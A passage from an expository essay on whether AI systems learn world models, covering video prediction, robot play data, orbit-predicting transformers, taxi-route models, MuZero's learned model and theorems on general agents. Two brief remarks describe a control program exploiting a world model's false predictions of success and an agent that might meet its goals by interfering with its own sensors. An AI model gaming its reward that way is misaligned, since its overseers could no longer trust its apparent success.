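where the sum runs over the possible actions. The passive prediction is thus an average over whatever people in the recordings tend to do. Suppose that people in a set of videos push a cup away nine times in ten and pull it towards them the rest of the time. A passive model should give a 90% chance that the cup will move away. This is accurate about the videos but little use to a robot that is about to pull.

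*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) makes a stronger argument against passive learning, which is that it captures correlations but not causes. If two wheels in a film always turn together, either wheel may be driving the other, or a hidden motor may be driving both. Someone has to stop one of the wheels to find out, but it doesn't have to be the learner. Videos are full of people pushing, dropping and stopping things, and a learner that can recognise these actions can use them as experiments. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, conclude that a machine without a body needs only a large enough set of relevant observations to work out causes and effects. A robot that chooses its own actions might need far fewer observations.

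Measurements support the view that models can learn a good deal by watching. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model based on LeCun's proposal that learns by predicting the hidden parts of videos. Each test paired a physically possible clip with an impossible one, such as a clip in which an object vanishes, and measured which clip departed further from the model's predictions. This was the impossible clip 98% of the time on one set of tests but only 62% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Even a version trained on just one week of video did better than chance. V-JEPA learned these basic physical regularities from video alone, so acting isn't necessary for learning them.

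*V-JEPA 2* (2025) needed only a little data about actions to control a robot. The model was trained first on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then predict the effects of an arm's movements. Given intermediate goals, it could plan how to grasp and move objects in places it had never seen, without practising those tasks. The videos had supplied most of what it needed to know about how things move, and the robot recordings connected this to the commands for the arm.

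### Towers built by trial and error

*WoW* (2025) argues that a model's physical intuition must come from extensive interaction with the real world. Its developers trained a video model on 2 million robot recordings, and it scored highest on a test of physical consistency that they had designed. This shows that training on robot data can work, but showing that interaction was necessary would require a comparison with a similar model that learned without such interaction.

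Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, made this kind of comparison, though in simulation. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, pictures of towers of two to four coloured cubes with one cube out of place. In one task, the model judged whether the tower was stable. In the others, it gave numbers for moving the misplaced cube, which was either on top of the tower or on the ground beside it.

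One group of models learned by trial and error. For each picture, the model produced 16 answers and received a reward for each, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the tower stood, the reward for moving a cube was 20*e*<sup>−*d*²</sup>, where *d* is the distance from the best position. A perfect move earned 20 points, a move one unit off earned 7.4, and a move two units off earned 0.4. If the tower fell, the reward was zero or less. The other group saw the correct answers and learned to reproduce them. Both groups trained on 10,000 pictures.

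Trial and error gave no clear advantage over copying correct answers. On new pictures, the models judged stability with 94% accuracy after trial and error and 97% after copying. When they had to lift a cube onto the tower, they scored an average of 17.3 out of 20 after trial and error and 19.9 after copying.

Neither trial and error nor copying taught the models much that carried over to other tasks. Models that had learned to centre the top cube almost perfectly scored slightly below zero when the cube started on the ground, though the only real difference was that the cube had to move further. The researchers also showed the models 100 photographs of real wooden towers. Models trained to judge stability got 60% right after trial and error and 59% after copying, both worse than people do.

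As with the word ratings, the model had the information it needed but didn't use it in its answers. Before any of this training, the researchers could already tell from the model's internal activations whether a tower was stable. A few pixels along the centre of each picture may have been enough to reveal this.

This is good evidence that letting a model choose and rewarding the results doesn't automatically teach it physics, but weaker evidence about the effect of having a body. The reward depended so heavily on distance from the centre that a model could do well by learning to centre cubes, without learning why towers fall. In the main experiment, the model also never saw the effect of its move. In another version, it saw a sequence of three pictures showing the effects of earlier moves, and what it learned there didn't transfer either. But somebody else had chosen those moves, and three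 pictures provide far less experience than a child gets from playing with blocks.

### Learning from dropped carrots

Interaction helps more clearly when a model needs to predict what happens after a mistake. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied video models that predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Developers usually train these models on demonstrations of a person successfully steering the arm through a task. The demonstrations therefore include few failures, and the models tend to predict success even for clumsy movements. For example, a gripper that should miss a carrot picks it up in the predicted video.

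Yin and colleagues had a robot play with objects such as a carrot, a bowl and a towel, sometimes unattended overnight. One AI model suggested things to try and another controlled the arm, which often fumbled. The researchers then trained the same video model on either six hours of this play or six hours of human demonstrations, and compared its predictions with real recordings using a measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

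| What happened | After demonstrations | After robot play |
|---|---|---|
| Successful action | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 |

Play made little difference to predictions of success, but it reduced the error for missed grasps by about 18%. With the full 30 hours of play, the model's predicted success rates for 18 control programs correlated at 0.88 with their success rates on the real robot. When the researchers instead used a model trained on demonstrations to improve a control program, the program learned to exploit the model's false predictions of success and then did worse on the real robot.

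Both kinds of data came from a real arm, so the experiment doesn't compare systems with and without bodies. But it does show why the choice of actions matters. Prediction error can correct a model only about events that occur in its data, and people demonstrating a task try not to drop things, so their demonstrations probably include few drops.

The dropped objects can be simulated. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) describes training video models on simulated failures and then testing them on recordings of real robots. For one model, this training improved a standard measure of image quality by 0.92 decibels on failed actions and 1.34 on successful ones, which means squared pixel errors were about 19% and 27% smaller. The simulated failures were useful because the simulator's physics was close enough to real physics. If its programmers had got friction wrong, the model would have learned the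 wrong friction, and only recordings of real objects could have revealed the mistake.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They count any consistent tie between symbols and something outside them as grounding, whether or not it involves being present in physical space. They collect five established definitions of intelligence and argue that a system would satisfy all of them if it had four abilities:

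1. Motivation requires ranking some states above others. Correlations among symbols provide no such ranking, so it has to come from outside, for example from people's preferences.
2. Prediction requires no grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone.
3. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, but the environment can be digital as long as it follows consistent rules.
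4. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to improve. Programs that mastered chess and Go had both without a body.

Three of the four abilities need grounding but none needs a body, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence doesn't need a body. They imagine a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money. It could sell software, compare how much each product earns and put more effort into the best one. A cooperative person would transfer the money and help the model use websites that block bots.

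The example is plausible, though the agent relies on people for any task that needs a body. The argument also depends on the definition of intelligence, as they acknowledge, and someone who counts skill with physical objects as part of intelligence could reject it. They reply that an agent in a digital environment doesn't need physical intuition. They add that a machine could in principle acquire this intuition from images and sound, but concede that a body may be the only practical way. V-JEPA's results suggest that a machine can learn at least simple expectations about objects without a body.

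Beaulieu and Kriegman go further and deny that moving through space is fundamentally different from other actions. A robot selects movements and a language model selects words, and each choice can affect what the system receives next. If a language model's output influences how people use words, it is in a similar position to a robot that moves the objects it sees. Engineers also decide in advance what both systems can detect. An image classifier won't become sensitive to temperature, even if that would help it classify images. By contrast, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a solution and supplied energy according to whether they responded to sound. The circuits developed a sensitivity to sound that he had not built in. Beaulieu and Kriegman would reserve the word "embodied" for systems that help make and maintain themselves, as organisms must to stay alive.

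Physical movement has no special power to produce knowledge, but the source of feedback matters. An online agent can use customers' payments to correct a mistaken idea of what software sells for, and a robot arm wouldn't help with that. But it can't learn from payments how easily a wet carrot slips out of a gripper. Somebody or something has to handle a carrot to find that out, though a model with no arm can learn from a recording. The recording covers only the carrots and movements that went into it, while a robot can also pick up a heavier carrot and see whether it slips.

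## A model that predicts orbits without learning gravity

Astronomers can't handle planets the way a robot handles objects, so they learned how planets move by watching them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted planetary positions very well but didn't explain why the orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained this with a gravitational force, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides.

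In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the law of force that Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped. But a model could predict this well by continuing ellipses, without representing force.

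### How extrapolation reveals an assumption

Someone who sees a rule turn 1 into 2, 2 into 4 and 3 into 6 will probably guess that it turns 4 into 8. Infinitely many other rules fit the three examples, so the guess reveals which kind of rule the person expects. A learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others is called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues designed an "inductive bias probe" to test whether a model's bias matches a particular theory of the world. For the orbits, it has five steps:

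1. The researchers choose the facts that the model ought to rely on. In Newtonian mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state of the system.
2. They invent 100 simple rules that each calculate a number from the state, and make a small dataset of 100 examples for each rule.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the orbit model on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
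4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits.
5. The researchers compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. If the model relies on the state, two inputs with nearly the same state should get nearly the same number from any one copy, whichever rule that copy learned. Inputs with very different states should usually get different numbers.

For comparison, they did the same with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the state directly. The orbit model did much worse, often giving similar numbers for very different states and different numbers for similar states.

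Vafa and colleagues also tried the probe on Othello and on a simpler game in which a marker moves along a row of squares. Their transformers almost always predicted legal moves in both. The probe gives two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures how well a model treats sequences that lead to the same state alike, and the second measures how well it tells different states apart. With five squares in the row, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an older kind of network that updates a running memory scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

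The models tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. In a row of five squares, for example, the marker can go either way from any of the middle three, so a model can predict a legal next move without distinguishing between those squares. A model with a low score can still have learned something useful. After further training, the Othello transformer predicted which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer with no earlier training on the game.

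### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the orbit model could predict force. They fine-tuned it on the correct force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a law that fit its predictions.

The researchers found the law by symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formula had to reproduce the model's predicted forces from the two masses and the distance, using operations such as multiplication, inverses and cosines. They ran the program on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When they ran it on the oracle's predictions,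 they got Newton's law all five times.

The oracle had an easier task, because it received the masses and distances that the transformer had to infer from positions. A planet's mass is especially hard to infer, since heavy and light planets follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly made up for this by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly affect each other's motion. That model's answers fitted *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>, which is also wrong, so the difficulty of inferring a planet's mass can't fully explain the errors.

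The model was small by current standards, and a larger one might do better. In a small test, the researchers gave three leading language models of 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' force estimates for the other times were poor. These models could certainly have recited Newton's law, so they probably had trouble recognising that it applied. The test doesn't show how well current models would do.

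Text-only models learn from what people write, which may be wrong, whereas the orbit model learned from simulated planetary positions that followed Newton's laws exactly, apart from rounding. Even so, accurate data about a physical system didn't ensure that the model would apply the right law to a new question. Its original training corrected it when it predicted the wrong position for a planet, but never tested what it would infer about forces.

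### Turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap with real streets in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took the start and end points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They then trained transformers to predict the next turn from only the start, the destination and the turns so far. Some learned from shortest routes, some from routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and some from random walks.

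Between 96% and 99% of the routes these models produced for new trips were possible, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. But the map researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

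Another test added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained possible.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly shortest routes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The researchers concluded that all three models had incoherent maps. Later work has shown that this was largely wrong for the random-walk model, which had an accurate map and used it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could reliably identify the taxi's current position from the model's internal states for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the state to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the turn that was right from there.

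The errors occurred because the model sometimes failed to track the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and the signal for the current one can become too weak to stand out. This happened most often when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

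The original conclusion still seems right for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. These models had seen few bad turns, so they had little chance to learn what to do after one, just as video models trained on careful demonstrations had trouble predicting dropped carrots. The model trained on random routes learned much more about the streets. All three kinds of data came from the same map, so the difference came from how much of it the routes covered and in what combinations.

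Changes to training can also help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on the same random walks six times instead of once. With detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary model produced valid routes 85% of the time. A model also trained to predict its own next internal state did so 95% of the time, and the map implied by its routes had only scattered, mostly local errors.

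### Did fine-tuning erase the answer?

The orbit study may have a similar problem, because fine-tuning changes the model it is meant to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the experiment without changing the orbit model. They trained only a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned model. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe given only the raw positions.

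Fine-tuning had also made it harder to read speed and distance from the model's internal state. Internò and colleagues think this was partly because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which encouraged shortcuts that worked only on that data. This is good evidence that the poor force predictions came partly from the test itself.

The probe result is weaker evidence that the model had learned Newton's law. The formula recovered from the probe contained a 1/*r*² term, but added it to another expression instead of multiplying it by the masses. Within a single orbit, the force depends only on distance, so a probe may be able to estimate it from any model that represents distance well. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The taxi study's critics answered this objection by editing the internal map and watching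 the turns change, whereas Internò and colleagues only read the force from the orbit model. Probing also measures something different from testing the model on a new task, since a model can contain information about force and still fail to apply it there.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training to find out what would make a transformer represent force. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models ordinary numerical coordinates and added random noise so that the models learned to cope with their own small errors.

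Liu and colleagues then varied how many earlier positions the model could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998 (where 1 is perfect), but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, *R*² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the 100-position model Keplerian and the two-position model Newtonian.

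Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because, over a short time Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration caused by gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A model that sees only two points can't trace an ellipse through a long series of positions, so calculating the bend is a natural way to predict the next one.

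This result shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent force from positions alone. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Every star in their data also exerted the same pull, and if the pull had varied, two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out the acceleration. The Newtonian model predicted long orbits less accurately than the Keplerian one, so choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have meant choosing the one that represented force less accurately.

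In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but also trained their model to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant as a planet orbits. This improved the model's forecasts, even though it didn't use the estimates to make them. Across their experiments, however, better estimates of physical quantities didn't always lead to better long-range forecasts.

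The data in the original orbit study did little to favor Newton's laws over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the small pulls that planets exert on one another, so each planet's path around its sun was a perfect ellipse. A model that learned to continue ellipses would have learned something true about every orbit in the data, and no amount of data of the same kind would have shown that it hadn't learned about force.

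Real planets pull on one another. By the 1820s, astronomers had noticed Uranus drifting from its predicted path, and in the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. They found it by telescope, without being able to move or touch it, but the discovery depended on observations that did not fit a perfect ellipse.

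## Agents trained by reward: when success requires an accurate model

The orbit models learned by watching, and their predictions had no effect on the planets. In reinforcement learning, which some of the tower-building models used, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in a game. A false model of the environment can lower the agent's score by leading it to make a bad move. But reward corrects only the mistakes that affect the score, so an agent might do very well with a model that is wrong in other ways.

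### MuZero and the rules of Go

AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by searching through possible moves. Its programmers gave it the rules, so it can work out exactly where each move would lead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which has to learn a substitute for the rules.

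MuZero first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a large set of numbers. For each candidate move, its learned model calculates a new hidden state and predicts the immediate reward, the value (the total reward to expect from then on) and the policy (how likely each next move should be). Training runs the model forward five moves and compares its predictions with the rewards and later results in a recorded game, and with the move probabilities from MuZero's own search.

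MuZero's training does not require its hidden state to match the real board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. MuZero can therefore invent, as Schrittwieser and colleagues put it, "the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them.

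### A false model with the right values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, describe exactly what a model trained in this way has to get right. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in state *s* is

*v*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let *ṽ*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) be the value that the model predicts. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π if

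*ṽ*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) = *v*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) for every policy π in Π and every state *s*.

Grimm and colleagues call this "proper" value equivalence, to distinguish it from an earlier, stricter version. The condition concerns only total rewards, so a model can meet it and still predict the wrong next state.

Suppose a game has two states, a green screen and a red one. Pressing a button earns 1 point on either screen, and waiting earns nothing. In the real game the colour changes after every action, but in the agent's model it never changes. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, always pressing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in both the game and the model, and always waiting is worth 0 in both. The model is therefore value equivalent for these two policies. An agent that plans with it will press every time, which is the best way to play, even though the model always predicts the wrong next screen.

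Testing more policies can expose the error. A player who presses only on green scores every other turn, which is worth about 5.3 starting from green, but the model predicts 10. A new goal, such as getting from the green screen to the red one, would expose a more serious failure. Any action achieves this goal, but it would be impossible according to the model.

A model can give the right value for every possible policy and still misrepresent the environment. In a grid of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues found such a model that allowed diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids. They proved that planning with a model of this kind still produces the best policy. A model can also be wrong about anything that never affects the reward, such as the background of an image.

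The stricter version of value equivalence tests the model with other ways of scoring the states, as well as the values that come from the real reward. If the test includes every policy and every way of scoring, only a perfectly accurate model can pass. False models can pass the weaker test because it uses only one reward.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

With some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero's training pushes its model towards value equivalence for only the policy MuZero is currently following. When they also trained the model on the values of past policies, MuZero's Atari scores improved slightly.

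He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the errors directly in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

The predictions were very accurate for the next few steps but got worse further ahead, even for the agent's own policy. They were also worse for unfamiliar actions. He and colleagues checked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole game and four in the others, and the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training were also poor at judging the better policies that the same agents learned later, so they would be little help in finding those policies.

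MuZero normally concentrates its search on moves that its policy favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and let the search try all moves equally, planning with the learned model worked only partly in the pole game and failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning helped somewhat in the pole and spacecraft games but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps the search to moves for which the model is fairly accurate.

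The errors may be smaller in games other than these three. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero planned as well as a program with the true rules, even when it searched for about 100 times longer than it had in training. But that search also followed MuZero's policy, so the result doesn't show that the model was accurate about moves a good player would never consider.

### Two bets on a stiff door

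An agent that has to pursue many different goals may need a more accurate model than MuZero, which learns each game with a single scoring rule. The classic argument for this is the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which proves much less than its common summary, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. In the theorem, a "model" is just the controller's rule for responding to each state, and that rule could be to do the same thing every time.

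Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more useful result by showing how to recover a model from an agent's choices. Suppose that a robot can push a stiff door, and that each push opens it with probability 0.3. An observer wants to work out this number without examining the robot's program or touching the door. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

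- It can turn left, then push the door on ten occasions, and succeed if the door opens at most *k* times.
- It can turn right, then push the door on ten occasions, and succeed if the door opens more than *k* times.

The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it has to choose the better bet. Its first turn shows which bet it chose. The observer repeats the question with different values of *k*.

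| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at *k* = 3, so the observer estimates that the door opens three times in ten. A less capable agent might switch too early or too late. For example, if its chance of success only has to be half of the best possible, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. More pushes make the estimate more precise. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and result to estimate all of the environment's transition probabilities.

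### How accurate the model must be

The theorem applies to environments with a limited number of states and actions, in which the probabilities stay the same and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. For every goal made up of at most *n* subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The observer's estimate then satisfies

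|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *P* is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and *P̂* is its estimate. The depth of the goals is *n*, which must be greater than 1, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. Each push of the door uses two subgoals, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first turn adds one more subgoal, so ten pushes need a depth of 21.

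If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error can be at most about 0.24 at *n* = 11, which allows five pushes, and about 0.07 at *n* = 101, which allows 50. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If *P* is 0.001, the error at *n* = 101 can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while knowing very little about an accident that happens once in a thousand tries.

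Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the models recovered from them would be accurate. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The paper presents the theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued that a robot could use the world as its own model. The theorem implies that a robot with many long-term goals must contain information about how the world works, however its engineers build it. The success of Brooks's can-collecting robot is consistent with this, because it had very few goals. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" describes the result better than "need",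 because the theorem shows that an observer can calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses a model to make those choices. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also count as containing a world model.

### Goals for the next step only

An agent whose goals all concern the next step needn't contain a model of this kind. If the robot has to open the door immediately, it only needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. Pushing is better whether the chances are 30% and 10% or 90% and 80%, so the choice doesn't reveal either number. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at every one-step goal may reveal nothing about the size of any of the probabilities. Repeated pushes reveal more because the agent has to compare the likely number of openings with *k*.

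MuZero plans many steps ahead, so short-term goals don't explain the errors in its model. The more important difference is that MuZero has one reward in each game, while the theorem requires an agent that can do well at many goals. An agent that relied on the false model of the coloured screens would fail if it had to bet on the next colour, by pressing the button for red or waiting for green, because it would always bet that the colour would stay the same. Similarly, the simulated foragers tended to evolve ordered percepts when the same percepts had to serve several goals.

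### When the environment changes

An agent's task also becomes more demanding when its goal stays the same but its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with enough of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model. They measure success by regret, the amount by which the agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. An agent with lower regret must have learned a more accurate model.

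They give the example of a doctor who uses patients' symptoms and medical histories to judge how much danger they are in. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. A correlation between a symptom and a disease may no longer hold there, and the doctor can't experiment on patients to find a new one. To keep making good judgements, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

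As in the door example, the proof depends on finding the point at which a choice switches, but here the observer changes the environment instead of the bet. She mixes interventions in different proportions and finds the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. From these mixtures she can work out the causal relations among everything that affects the payoff, including things the agent can't observe.

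An agent may need to know more to cope with changes to its environment than to achieve new goals. With the two wheels that always turn together, knowing how they move as a pair is enough for any goal, but it is no longer enough if someone holds one of them still.

The causal theorem applies only to agents that can cope with a wide range of changes to every relevant part of the environment. Its proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the situation they concern, such as a doctor's judgement about a patient's risk. It doesn't cover a robot's decision to push a door, because the push changes the door's position. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the result to some sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. It also points out that both this theorem and the one about goals assume that someone tells the agent which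 task or environment it faces. An agent that has to work this out for itself must keep the relevant information in its memory.

### A robot that can't see the door

Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about goals to both cases, provided the failure rate is below one half. This method requires the limit because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that the observer needs only a small set of simple goals, each with two alternatives.

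The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, as it would if the robot couldn't see or feel the door. The goals have no time limit, so the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It only has to get its first turn right, and the right choice depends on how often the door opens. The robot may never know whether it succeeded, and the theorem doesn't explain how it could have learned the probability that the door opens. Training could teach it this if the rewards came from someone who could see the door.

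This works only because the goals are about the door. If they were about the robot's observations, and those were the same whether or not the door opened, the best policy wouldn't depend on how often it opened, so nobody could recover the probability from the robot's choices. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove a related result for agents that see only part of their environment. If an observer can repeatedly reset the environment, an agent that is optimal on a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of how its observations change. An accurate model of observations can still leave out facts that don't affect them. An agent with goals about its observations may also succeed by interfering with its sensors.

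### Models that are accurate in places

The requirement to do well at every goal is also hard to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal of some depth at which the agent does worse.

This limits what longer goals can show about an agent's model. Suppose that an agent's chance of success, compared with the best possible, falls by 1% with each additional subgoal. As goals get longer, *n* − 1 in the bound grows while 1 − δ shrinks. If *P* is 0.5, the bound is lowest at a depth of about 100, where it still allows an error of 0.12, and the guarantee weakens at greater depths.

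Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's model one transition at a time. They use goals whose best chance of success depends on a single probability, such as the chance that a push opens the door. They certify that part of the agent's model if its choices between bets are consistent with the true probability. In one comparison at a depth of 100, their bound on the error for certified transitions was about 0.7 percentage points, while the bound from Richens and colleagues was about 5.3.

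They also tested the method in a simulated maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door where the agent's model had passed the check, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper where the model had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops.

The check requires the true probability, or a reliable estimate from a simulator or past data. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour alone can't show whether its model is accurate, because an observer can construct a false model in which a badly performing agent appears to do well. For example, a robot that keeps betting that the door will stay shut would be choosing sensibly in a world where the door almost never opened. To tell whether the robot's model is accurate, the observer has to know how the door really behaves or how well the robot performs. Richens and colleagues avoid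 this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

### A simulated door is enough

None of these theorems requires a physical environment, because they define an environment as a set of states and probabilities, which could belong to a room, a board game or a simulation. All the experiments described here ran in software, and the agents had no bodies. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have faced similar demands, since an animal that risks death can't practise a dangerous task before it has to succeed. But a programmer can impose the same demands by rewarding success at many goals.

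The theorems also don't determine what an agent's internal states refer to. Newman's problem applies here too, since the robot would make the same choices if the number 0.3 referred to a lamp in an environment with the same structure.

A simulation can also be wrong, as with the simulated robot failures. If the programmers made the simulated door too easy to open, a robot that mastered enough goals there would contain a model that was accurate for that door but wrong about a real one. More training in the same simulation couldn't correct this, because the robot's choices would already be right for the simulated door.

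## Computer-checked proofs: truth without a physical environment

Whether a mathematical proof is valid depends only on its premises and the rules of logic, so a computer can check it without a camera or a robot arm. Chess is similar in that a program applying the rules of the game is playing real chess, whereas a program that simulates a door can be wrong about real doors.

### How Lean checks a proof

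In a formal proof, every step goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. There are usually too many steps for a person to check, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. Lean is the one they use most. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* begins with a very short example:

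`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

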